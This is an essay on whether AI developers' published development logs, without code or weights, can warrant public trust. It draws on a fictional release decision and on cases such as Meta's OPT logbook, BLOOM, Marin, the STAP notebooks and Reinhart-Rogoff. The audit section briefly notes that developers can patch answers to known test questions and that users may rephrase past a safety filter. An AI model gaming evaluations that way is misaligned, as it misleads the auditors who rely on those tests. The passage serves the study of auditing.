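# Publishing AI development logs without the code: can written reasoning earn public trust?

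## What a development log is and what it leaves out

A development log is a written record of how and why people built a system as they did. Laboratories, engineers and software teams have long kept such logs for their own use. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers now publish theirs, describing their decisions and reasons, failed attempts, and the incidents that followed. These developers often keep the source code and the weights private. The source code is the set of programs they use to train, test and run a model. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

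Suppose a company releases a model with twenty pages on why it made each choice, but publishes neither code nor weights. Readers then know which reasons the company is willing to give. How much they learn from this depends on when the company wrote the pages, what it left out, and whether anyone outside the company can check them.

### One decision, four records

A fictional developer has a new model that writes better code than the old one but more often helps with harmful requests. Its staff send both models 1,000 harmful requests, 120 of them in German. The old model complies with 10 and the new one with 40. The new model complies with only 12 when a filter blocks suspicious requests first. The company releases the new model with the filter on.

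A decision journal is a dated entry, written before anyone knows the outcome, that gives a decision, its reasons and what the writer expects. The habit comes from advice on personal judgment. According to The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the investment writer Michael Mauboussin to buy a cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. The template in the Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* asks for the alternatives and a percentage of confidence, and leaves room to add the actual outcome later. The fictional company's entry might run:

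> 3 March. We release on 10 March with the filter on. The coding score is up from 61 to 74, and the filter brings harmful answers down to 12 in 1,000, close to the old model's 10. The alternative was six weeks of retraining. I am 80% sure that fewer than 20 users will report a harmful answer in the first month.

A design rationale records the options for a design, the arguments for each and the choice:

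> We chose a filter to bring harmful answers back down to the old level. It is ready now, but users who rephrase may get past it. Retraining would deal with the cause, but it would take six weeks and may weaken the model's coding. Releasing the model as it stands would mean four times as many harmful answers.

A logbook holds the running notes of a team training a model, day by day:

> 2 March, 23:40. Third filter run finished, first two crashed. 12/1000. But 58 of the German requests timed out and the script counts a time-out as a refusal. Rerun if we get machines. Last week's version of the model: 22/1000 with no filter, coding 70.

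The development log descends from the laboratory notebook, where bound pages and permanent ink make it hard to alter an old entry. A few scientists post their notebooks online as they work, a practice called open-notebook science. Software can also keep a log. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which AI agents train language models, the agent records the motive, method, settings and result after each round of work, and marks the round as completed, failed or blocked.

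An incident report, or postmortem, is an account of something that went wrong, its causes and the response:

> On 19 March users found that the model answered harmful requests in German. We had trained the filter on few German examples, and our test missed the gap because it counted time-outs as refusals. We have retrained the filter and corrected the test.

Someone who read only the journal and the rationale would see a sensible decision with sensible reasons, but wouldn't learn about the time-outs or the earlier version of the model, which might have been a better candidate. This could happen without anyone lying, because whoever wrote the journal may never have opened the logbook. Companies also issue model cards, which are short standard documents on a model's intended use, test results and limits, and system cards, which are long reports on a new model's tests, risks and safeguards.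 Both are even further removed from the notes of 2 March.

### Where design rationale came from

Design rationale began outside software. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described an issue-based information system, a method for setting out an argument. A group writes down an issue as a question, then the possible answers, called positions, then the arguments for and against each position. The group handles new issues that come up along the way in the same manner. Kunz and Rittel intended it for planning groups and public agencies, and three paper versions were already in use, two of them in government. In 1988 Rittel and Douglas Noble argued that the method makes design "transparent", meaning that observers as well as participants can trace how a group reached its decision.

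Jeff Conklin and co-workers turned the method into a computer tool for software engineers in the late 1980s. In 1989 MacLean, Young and Moran published a notation for questions and options that also lists criteria and marks whether each option does well or badly on each one. For the fictional release, the criteria would be delay, coding skill and harmful answers, and a reader could see which ones the company had sacrificed.

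Later formats got shorter. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compares five templates for recording decisions about software architecture, the basic structure of a program. Tyree and Akerman's template, from 2005, is one or two pages long. Michael Nygard's architecture decision record, from 2011, takes three to five short paragraphs. As arc42 explains it, the record has headings for title, context, decision, status and consequences, and the writer should list the bad consequences as well as the good. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide to the format, credits Nygard with the name and with arguing for a lightweight document, but not with the idea of a decision log. The format spread because teams could adopt it easily. According to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), it is less expressive for decisions of medium or high complexity. Releasing a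 powerful AI model is surely such a decision.

Nogueira and colleagues also had 33 software engineering students try Nygard's template and a more structured one, and Nygard's got the higher overall score. But the scoring favored templates that were quick to fill in and that students would recommend. It gave the least weight to comprehension, which was measured only by whether students could pick out the main fields. The scores are therefore useful evidence about the burden on writers, but they show almost nothing about what a stranger could learn from a completed template.

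Nygard's format also relied on readers having access to the code. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), the post that introduced the format, colleagues keep the records in the same private repositories as the projects and send each other links to the latest version. A colleague who doubted a record could check it against the code, but public readers can't do this if a company publishes only the records.

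Even when the code is available, the format has gaps. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing reasons alongside each code change, points out that architecture decision records explain choices such as which database to use but omit the far more numerous small choices inside the code, which are also the ones teams most often lose. Counting a time-out as a refusal is the kind of small choice these records would leave out. The records also routinely go out of date, because someone has to update them by hand. Nogueira and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,000 open-source projects, which found that developers rarely write down their architectural reasons at all.

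### What a developer can open to outsiders

A developer who wants outsiders to know more than the log contains can grant them several kinds of access.

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send it requests and read the answers | Ask for something harmful in German and watch the model comply |
| Weights | Run the model without its safeguards, study its inner workings, train it further | Repeat the unfiltered result of 40 in 1,000, but learn nothing about the filter |
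| Source code | Read how the developer trained and tested the model | Find the line that counts time-outs as refusals |
| Training data | See what the model or the filter learned from | See how few German examples the filter had |
| Transcripts (full records of what an AI agent read, wrote and did in one run) | Check a reported result against what happened | Find the 58 requests that got no answer |

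*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets auditors only use the model, grey-box access also shows them some internal signals, and white-box access opens all of its internals, including the weights. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers code, data, documentation and the findings of internal tests, and a development log belongs there. Other papers define these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means that an investigator has the logs, prompts and agent records of a deployed system but not the weights. A company's promise of "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the company says which definition it is using. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a plainer term, closed-weight model, for a model that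 people can reach only through an interface, without access to its code or weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. A log alone does not meet that minimum. Black-box testing also has limits. Casper and colleagues note that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

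The log is more than a weak substitute for the weights, though, because it can record the developer's reasons, which the weights do not contain. In the scheme that Casper and colleagues set out, outside-the-box access does not let anyone test the model, but it does let people evaluate the developer's methods and data, which white-box access does not. Somebody could run the fictional model for a year and never discover that the company had considered six weeks of retraining.

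How much an evaluator learns from outside-the-box access depends on how detailed it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what a developer can share about its internal tests. The lowest level is a bare assertion, such as OpenAI's statement to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Higher levels add the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the highest includes the full reports, with transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. With the transcripts, an evaluator can tell whether a low score reflects what the model cannot do or a test that did not work, as with the 58 time-outs.

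### When, how much, and on whose word

A contemporaneous record is made as events happen, whereas a retrospective account is written afterwards. In *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what the record of a decision must contain, Brandes (2026) grants that a later record may be accurate but argues that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. American law takes a similar approach to government agencies. Under a rule the Supreme Court restated in 2020, judges review the grounds an agency gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Retrospective accounts also call for caution because people who know how events turned out remember the beginning differently. A date on a page is weak evidence of when the page was written, because the author wrote the date too. A hash commitment is stronger evidence. The developer publishes a short code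 that fixes the content of a private document, so that others can later detect any change. This proves that the text existed by a certain day, but not that it was true.

A record can also be complete or selected. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes the fullest kind, which logs every dataset version, training setting, test result and release decision in a form that exposes tampering. It also warns that such logs can run to terabytes, contain proprietary techniques and take an expert to interpret. The public will almost certainly see only a selection made by the developer. Brandes relies here on a result by Zhao and colleagues about AI agents: a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. Protection against tampering does not help, because an intact log can still be incomplete. For example, the fictional company could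 publish hash commitments for a hundred pages of its logbook and never make one for the page of 2 March.

A record can also look complete but leave out reasons. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each decision to restrict a user's content. Brandes drew 25 of these statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model graded it, with Brandes checking the grades, but most of these legally required explanations were formulaic.

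Anyone who reads only the record has to take the author's word that it is true. Brandes wrote three synthetic decision records and made 164 faulty copies, each with a single defect. Validation against the standard format caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. These counts mean little, since Brandes chose the defects. But a false record in the right form also passed every check, including the stricter ones that Brandes added. That result does not depend on the sample, because any procedure that uses only the record must treat a true record and a false one of the same form alike. To establish the truth, someone has to check the items the record cites or a second record by a party the developer does not control.

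How much of a log readers can check depends on what else the developer has released. If the company published the number of complaints, anyone could check the journal's forecast of fewer than 20. An outsider with access to the model could roughly test the figure of 12 in 1,000. But only someone with the company's internal documents could check whether it considered retraining and rejected it for the stated reason. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the developer's reasons, even though recording them is the purpose of a development log.

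### Warranted trust

If readers trust a company more after reading its log, a survey can measure that felt trust. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the philosopher Onora O'Neill's case against pursuing felt trust for its own sake, since the clients of the fraudster Bernie Madoff trusted him too. The better aim is well-placed trust, which rests on evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. O'Neill doubts that publishing material is enough to supply it, because readers often cannot understand or assess what they find. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a sharper test, under which trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. If a user trusts a model for its polished interface, making its predictions worse would not reduce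 that trust, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. The paper is about trust in AI models, but the test also applies to the companies that build them. If readers would trust a careless company just as much because a gifted writer had produced the same log for it, the log has not warranted their trust. A careless company has reason to produce such a log because, as O'Neill observes in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. A log does better on this test the more it contains that a careless company would struggle to produce, such as dated forecasts that came true or test results that strangers can repeat.

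## The case that published reasoning is enough

Suppose two companies release the same model with the same filter, including a line of code that counts a time-out as a refusal. At the first company, nobody noticed the time-outs. At the second, an engineer reported them and asked for a week to rerun the test, but a manager refused because customers expected the model on 10 March. The code and weights are identical, so inspecting them would not tell the companies apart. Most people would judge the second company far more harshly, because it knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

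The best argument for publishing reasons is that they give the public information that is mostly missing from the code. An expert can work out from the code what a company built. To judge the company, the public also needs to know what its staff knew and feared, which options they rejected, and whose objections the managers overruled.

In other kinds of engineering, too, physical evidence may not show how people made a decision. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the wreckage and the launch film pointed to a seal in a booster rocket. Nobody could have learned from this evidence that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before and that their managers had overruled them. A presidential commission learned this from witnesses and documents, and concluded that the decision to launch was flawed.

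More people can also understand written reasons than code. Few citizens can read a training program, but a teacher or a member of parliament can follow a company's choice between adding a quick filter and spending six weeks retraining the model, and can object to it. If the company writes that it skipped retraining to beat a rival's launch date, they can object to that without checking anything else.

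Publishing its reasons can also commit a company to future action. Suppose the company writes that it will withdraw a model if more than 20 users report harmful answers. If 50 do and the model stays on sale, anyone can point to the broken promise, whether or not the company meant it. AI companies' incident reports also give reasons, but only after something has gone wrong.

But the second company could delete the engineer's report and publish the same log as the first. So anyone who thinks published reasoning is enough needs a practice that makes deletions difficult, or at least visible. Few people defend this view outright, and those who have published their reasoning most fully have usually released data or code with it. Their records are still the best evidence of how much the reasoning adds.

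### Open-notebook science

Some chemists dealt with deletion by publishing everything as they went, including failed and ambiguous experiments. Jean-Claude Bradley, a chemist at Drexel University, named this practice open-notebook science in 2006. His own project, UsefulChem, made and screened compounds that might treat malaria. Open-notebook science had the slogan "no insider information", meaning that a stranger should have everything the chemists had when they drew their conclusions.

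Readers could trace a claim to a single experiment. A paper on improving the Ugi reaction, which joins four ingredients in one step, relied on three batches of a product. For each batch, the chemists cited the numbered notebook page for the spectrum, the measurement that identifies a substance.

Supporters also designed labels for partly open notebooks. A notebook could be labelled "all content" or "selected content", and "immediate" or "delayed". Only one with all its content released immediately counted as fully open. A company that publishes extracts from its log on the day it releases a model would get the labels "selected content" and "delayed". AI developers could easily adopt these labels, and a reader who saw "selected content" would at least know that parts of the log were missing.

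The best-known product of the movement is the Open Notebook Science Challenge, which began on 28 September 2008. Contributors measured how well various compounds dissolve in liquids other than water, so that chemists could build models to choose better solvents. Anyone could contribute a measurement or ask for one. Students in the United States and Britain competed for a monthly prize of $500, and the supplier Sigma-Aldrich shipped them free chemicals. By February 2014 the project had more than 7,672 measurements from at least four institutions, which is a lot of data for what seems to have been a small group of people.

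A reader who doubted one of these measurements could check it by dissolving the same compound in the same liquid. Nobody can easily repeat a training run that used a thousand chips for two months, so readers of an AI log depend much more on its author.

A more basic objection is that Bradley's open-notebook science includes the raw data, so a log without data doesn't qualify. A company that withholds its test results therefore can't claim the credibility the chemists earned. For factual claims, such as 12 harmful answers in 1,000, I see no good reply the company could make.

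Raw data would not settle claims about what the company considered or feared either. A spectrum could show whether one of Bradley's reactions had worked, but not why he had tried it. Still, data help readers check reasons indirectly. If the company says it rejected retraining because retraining weakens a model's coding, but its data include no test of that, readers know the reason may be untested.

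### The STAP notebooks

In January 2014, the journal *Nature* published two papers by Haruko Obokata, a biologist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and her co-authors. They reported that briefly bathing ordinary mouse cells in weak acid could turn them into stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue, and called the effect stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency, or STAP. Within weeks, readers had spotted images that looked altered or reused, other laboratories were failing to repeat the result, and RIKEN had opened an inquiry.

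The investigating committee asked for Obokata's laboratory notebooks and received two, covering about three years of work. The entries had so few dates and details that the committee could not trace the disputed images to particular experiments. On 1 April it announced two findings of misconduct, one over a spliced image and one over pictures that matched some in her doctoral thesis. Obokata said she had made honest mistakes and had more notebooks. The authors retracted both papers in July.

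The thin notebooks counted against Obokata because a scientist who has done an experiment can normally show a written record of it. They could not prove fraud, since an honest but careless scientist might keep equally thin notebooks. A second committee settled the scientific question in December, mainly by analysing the DNA of stored samples. It concluded that the supposed STAP cells came from embryonic stem cells, a well-known type that had contaminated the experiments. It could not establish who was responsible or whether the contamination was deliberate.

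The notebooks helped expose a weak claim, but the committee needed the cells to find out what had really happened, and would have needed them even if the notebooks had been thick and tidy. The same is probably true of a development log. Gaps and contradictions in a log are stronger evidence against a developer than a full and consistent log is in its favour. RIKEN could also demand the notebooks unedited, which readers of a published log cannot do.

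### Reasoning transparency

A complete account can still leave readers unsure how far to rely on each claim. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a way to avoid this, which he called reasoning transparency. It aims to help readers decide how much an analysis should change their minds. He advised writers to open with a summary linked to the supporting detail, identify the most important considerations, and state their confidence in each major claim and their support for it. He wrote that readers also want to know what could change the author's mind.

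The support for a claim can be weak as long as the writer admits it. Muehlhauser accepts support ranging from careful study of a paper to a source the writer has forgotten but remembers trusting. In one of his reports, he warned that some cost estimates came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In another, he gave a numerical probability that he had missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind. A reader could check how many he missed by searching for more.

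The fictional company's rationale said that retraining "may weaken the model's coding". Following this advice, its author might have written:

> I am 60% confident that retraining would lower our coding score by more than three points. I base this on one run last year and a conversation with the training team. Nobody has tried it on this model. A two-day trial showing a smaller drop would change my mind.

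A reader now knows that the company could have run a two-day trial and didn't. The original sentence was true but left out that fact, which is the most useful one about the decision.

Muehlhauser said readers need not assume that his probabilities were accurate, only that he had made clear what he was claiming. His list of what readers want to know also includes whether they can get the data. His model of thoroughness was a malaria charity review with 125 endnotes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, though he thought meeting that standard would take most writers too much work. A reader could generally follow those notes to a source, whereas a company's notes would mostly lead to internal documents.

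Muehlhauser also allowed that writers sometimes can't share the basis for a view, and should then say so. This is reasonable advice for an analyst with no stake in the answer, but a company could follow it by stating that its confidence rests on confidential tests, which wouldn't help readers judge whether the tests were any good. Whether the statement would still make readers trust the company more is an empirical question.

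### Meta's OPT logbook

AI developers have published a few logs detailed enough to show what such a record contains. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Meta also published a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept the training going. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the purpose was to help other researchers build on the work and to disclose how much computing and human effort it had taken.

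Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT*, the paper that accompanied the model, that they trained it on 992 chips. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They also estimate that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. At the speed they reported, the computation needed about 34 days, but the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

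Training also went wrong. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, should fall as training proceeds, but in this run it sometimes shot up. The team usually responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They had planned to raise the rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it smoothly to a tenth of its peak, but they made a series of unplanned changes.

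The other remedies had mixed results. The engineers switched to a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. They reset a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from vanishing, which cured only some of the upsets. Early in the run they also lowered the limit on the size of a single update from 1.0 to 0.3, and found that this helped.

Zhang and colleagues explain that papers usually leave such details out because testing them would cost far too much. To find out which change had worked, a team would have to repeat the run without each one in turn. The engineers recorded what they did and what happened next, but they often could not know whether the first had caused the second, so even an honest log written at the time can contain mistaken reasons.

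Meta advertised that developing OPT-175B had produced one-seventh of the carbon emissions of GPT-3, based on estimates of 75 tons and 500 tons. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues estimated that their total roughly doubled once they counted trial runs, smaller comparison models and downtime. They hoped the logbook would draw attention to the gap between estimates that assume training goes smoothly and the emissions from actual development.

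### BLOOM and Marin

Meta published its logbook after its run had ended, but BigScience, an international research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, let people follow its run as it happened. BigScience announced that it had started training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 11 March 2022, and gave an address for questions. It released intermediate checkpoints and copied the raw training log to a public site once an hour, according to a copy of its project page on ecosyste.ms. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the run took about three and a half months on 384 chips of a French public supercomputer. The project's online repository, BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, holds scripts, logs, detailed chronicles of the main training runs and a summary of lessons learned.

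Publishing hourly makes it much harder to drop an awkward episode later, because somebody may already have seen it. The chronicles also explain why the team made its decisions. BLOOM, for example, has an extra layer that rescales the numbers entering the network. BigScience's tests on smaller models had shown that this layer made them worse at unfamiliar tasks. The team included it anyway because it had helped with instability in an earlier attempt at a model of more than 100 billion parameters. The team later acknowledged that the number format used in that attempt may have caused the instability. BLOOM used a different format, so it may never have needed the layer. Someone who had only the code would probably take the layer for an improvement.

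Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, has taken the practice further. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments and training logs as well as its models. Each experiment has its own public page on the software site GitHub, and according to Marin's guidelines, the sequence of experiments is a complete record of the development process. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives a conclusion for each experiment it covers, including ideas that did not work. It describes one method for choosing settings as "not worth it" compared with the team's own rule of thumb.

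Because so much is public, readers can compare different accounts of the same events. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept a 32-billion-parameter model going over a summer. Around step 70,000 the loss began to spike, and after several fixes failed, the team stopped the spikes by changing the model's architecture. It later found that test-like material from a mathematics dataset had contaminated the last phase of training and that its method of shuffling the data was faulty, so it ran that phase again. The post is open about these problems but praises Google's chips as completely reliable. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) is more critical of the run. Hall writes that the team had guessed at the settings and used "cobbled-together infrastructure" on machines it could lose at any moment, and that the model "somehow limped across the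 finish line". The two accounts do not contradict each other on the main facts, but they give different impressions of how well the team had the run under control. Readers can use the experiment records to judge for themselves.

Marin's largest run so far began in August 2026 and finished its main phase of training on 5 November. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Four days later, Dial (2026) published his account of the design, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The team had 768 chips and a December deadline, and each week it asked whether to spend another week making the training faster or to launch. It stayed close to the design of two earlier models because both had trained without any spikes in the loss, and a failed run would have been a serious setback. The deadline had a lot to do with the design, but someone who read only the code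 might have assumed that the team thought it the best possible one.

Dial also describes faults that the team found before launch. One calculation went wrong about once in 10,000 steps, on about one run in ten. A setting looked fine until someone raised a learning rate by a fifth, and then the largest spike in a measure of instability went from about six times the typical value to about sixty times. Dial wrote this account afterwards, but he links the faults to the numbered pages where the team discussed them, so readers can compare his account with what the team wrote at the time.

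The team also published a forecast in advance. It used runs 300 times smaller to predict the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the non-profit that now employs Marin's engineers. Dial said two earlier forecasts had come within 1% of the result, and Hall reported in September that the new run was matching its predictions. An accurate forecast is good evidence of careful work, because a careless team would struggle to make one.

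Predicting a benchmark score shows that a team understands training, but it reveals little about whether the team would hold back a dangerous model. Open Athena also called the forecast a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. A result well above the forecast would therefore count as a success even though the forecast was inaccurate. Outsiders can check the score because Marin releases its weights. If a company kept its weights private and reported its own score, readers would have to trust the company about the result as well as the forecast.

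Marin also risks less than most companies by being frank about its models' weaknesses. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Snowball, another of its models, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Few companies would publish that about a product. Marin's models are meant to approach the frontier, and Dial's account suggests that such models lose value gradually as their quality falls. The most powerful commercial models are mostly meant to be customers' first choice, and on the same account a model like that is worth little unless it is the best. It would therefore be a mistake to expect their makers to be as frank as Marin just because they had adopted the same format.

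### What the OPT logbook alone would have taught

If Meta had published only the 114 pages in 2022, readers would still have learned how fragile large training runs were and how much of the work consisted of dealing with broken machines. Engineers elsewhere could have tried some of the remedies. Meta AI later said the notes might especially help newcomers to the field. Readers might also have thought well of a team that admitted to so many problems. They would have had some reason to, since a company that only wanted to look competent would probably not have published the notes.

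They would have learned much less about the finished model, because a log of crashed machines and learning rates can't replace testing it. Zhang and colleagues tested the model and found that it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and that it showed more stereotyped bias than GPT-3 in most categories. They thought a likely cause of the bias was its training data, which included a large collection of Reddit conversations. The paper reports these findings, and researchers with access to the weights could repeat the tests.

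The paper also contains the best real example of what published reasons add. Meta's researchers knew of methods for reducing toxic output but chose not to apply them, because their main aim was to reproduce GPT-3. They considered the technology premature for commercial use, and Meta restricted the model to non-commercial research. Anyone with the weights could discover that the model tended to produce toxic text, but only the written explanation shows that Meta knew this, chose not to fix it and limited the release. People need that explanation to debate whether the decision was responsible.

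Zhang and colleagues did not think their written record was sufficient. They released their code partly to cover anything they had failed to mention, and called it "the final source of truth" for many details of how they had built the model. Even a team that tried to be complete and published a long logbook expected to have missed things. This doesn't refute the case for publishing reasons, because they were writing about technical details rather than motives.

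One real case is closer to the thought experiment. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *ML Engineering*, list six public training logs from 2021 to 2023. One is an appendix to the paper on BloombergGPT, a language model for finance whose weights Bloomberg kept private. It describes training runs that the team abandoned. Engineers can compare those failures with the ones that Meta and BigScience reported, and an invented account would have had to get many technical details right. Most readers have probably been right to believe it. But Bloomberg had little to gain by inventing failed runs, whereas a company defending its decision to release a risky model would have a lot to gain by embellishing its account.

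## The case for releasing code, data or weights, and the reasons for holding them back

A company can write an honest log and still get the facts wrong, because people can only write down what they know. Suppose nobody at the fictional company had noticed that its test script counted time-outs as refusals. Its staff would have reported 12 harmful answers in 1,000 and believed the figure was right. An outsider with the script might have found the mistake in an afternoon.

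The best argument for releasing code, data or weights is that an honest mistake often leaves no gaps or contradictions for readers of a written account to find. Economics and medicine each have a famous example of such a mistake.

### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which compared public debt with economic growth in 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009. They sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of its public debt to its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produced that year. Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower groups and −0.1% in the top group, where debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending after the financial crisis often cited the paper. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which passed the US House of Representatives,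 cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figures and kept failing. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Robert Pollin, one of the professors guiding him, assumed the student was wrong and took about a month to change his mind. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their data online with full sources, but hadn't said exactly which series, years and methods they used. In early April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. Less than two weeks later, he, Pollin and Michael Ash posted a paper that corrected the average for the top group to 2.2%.

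*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, the published version by Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), explains the difference. The most famous fault was a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also dropped several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without mentioning it in their paper. They also gave every country in the top group the same weight, however long it had been there. Britain's 19 years of high debt, with average growth of 2.4%, counted the same as one year in New Zealand, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Someone also copied that 7.6 into the summary as 7.9.

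Herndon and colleagues worked out how much each problem mattered:

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Dropped years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Dropped years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

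No single problem changed the result much. Most of the distortion came from New Zealand, whose economy grew fast in three of the four dropped years. With those years included, its average growth in the top group is 2.6%. Without them, only 1951 is left, and because each country counts equally, that bad year makes up one-seventh of the result. The World Economic Forum guide attributes the −0.1% to the formula error, as most retellings do, but Reinhart and Rogoff's deliberate choices distorted the result more. Readers of their paper could not have known about the error or the dropped years.

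Critics needed the spreadsheet to find out what Reinhart and Rogoff had done, but they also needed a design rationale to judge whether it was reasonable. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error and accepted that growth does not fall sharply at any clear level of debt, but they did not explain why they had dropped the postwar years for three countries and kept them for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four years concerned. The weighting is also partly a matter of judgment. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year elsewhere, but they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never argued for their choice.

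### The Duke cancer signatures

In November 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported a way to predict which cancer patients would respond to a given drug. They took laboratory cell lines that were especially sensitive or resistant to the drug, identified the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and looked for the same pattern in patients. Other papers had cited the work 212 times by August 2009. Coombes recounts in *Cell Lines, Chemotherapy Response, and the Need for Reproducible Research* that Duke also began clinical trials based on it.

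Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, looked into the method because colleagues wanted to use it. Much of the raw data was public, but the Duke team had not described its steps well enough for anyone to repeat them. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) rebuilt the analysis in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* by working backwards from the data and the published results.

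They began by counting the patients in each group. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team had tested its predictions on 122 patients, 23 of them labeled sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The study that supplied the patients' data listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. The totals matched but the proportions were nearly reversed, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. If so, a doctor who trusted the test would give the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

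Potti and a colleague replied that the labels were accurate and the method "reproducible and robust", and they posted a data file. The file had no gene or sample names, so Baggerly and Coombes matched its numbers against public measurements one row at a time. This confirmed that the cell line labels were reversed. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke team then published a correction with a new list of 95 samples, but only 80 were distinct, and six were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

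For another drug, cisplatin, the published gene list was off by one row, so almost every gene on it was the neighbor of the right one. After correcting for this, Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce 41 of the 45 genes. The Duke team had singled out the other four, which are linked to DNA repair, as a biological reason to believe the result, since cells can resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA. But the team's own software did not select those four genes, and two of them weren't on the chips that produced the data. This should worry anyone who relies on published reasons, because the explanation made sense and made the result more convincing but did not come from the analysis.

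The predictions also failed. The area under the curve, a standard score for such tests, is the chance that the test ranks a random patient who responded to treatment above a random patient who did not. Guessing would score about 0.5. A breast cancer study reported a score of 0.943 for its best drug, but when Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt the predictions, the closest they could get was 0.348.

By then, a trial was using the method to choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed for lung cancer patients, and the pemetrexed labels were also reversed. Duke ended the trials in 2010, and in 2015 a federal investigation found that Potti had knowingly used false data. Baggerly and Coombes could find the errors without deciding whether they were honest mistakes, which is a great advantage of having the material.

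Raw data alone made the job possible but very slow. *Nature Genetics* required researchers to deposit their raw data, but a survey of 18 of its papers, cited by Baggerly and Coombes, found that 10 could not be reproduced even in principle. Baggerly and Coombes thought that journals would eventually have to require complete scripts as well as raw data.

### Open models

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, releases its Olmo language models together with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and test results. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, and that a developer's assurances are not enough. The post gives three examples of research that it says depended on fully open models:

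- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights and training data to study demographic bias in medical uses. They also checked whether the date at which a model says its knowledge ends matches the information it relies on.
- Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies of test questions in the training data can make a model seem to improve more than it has.
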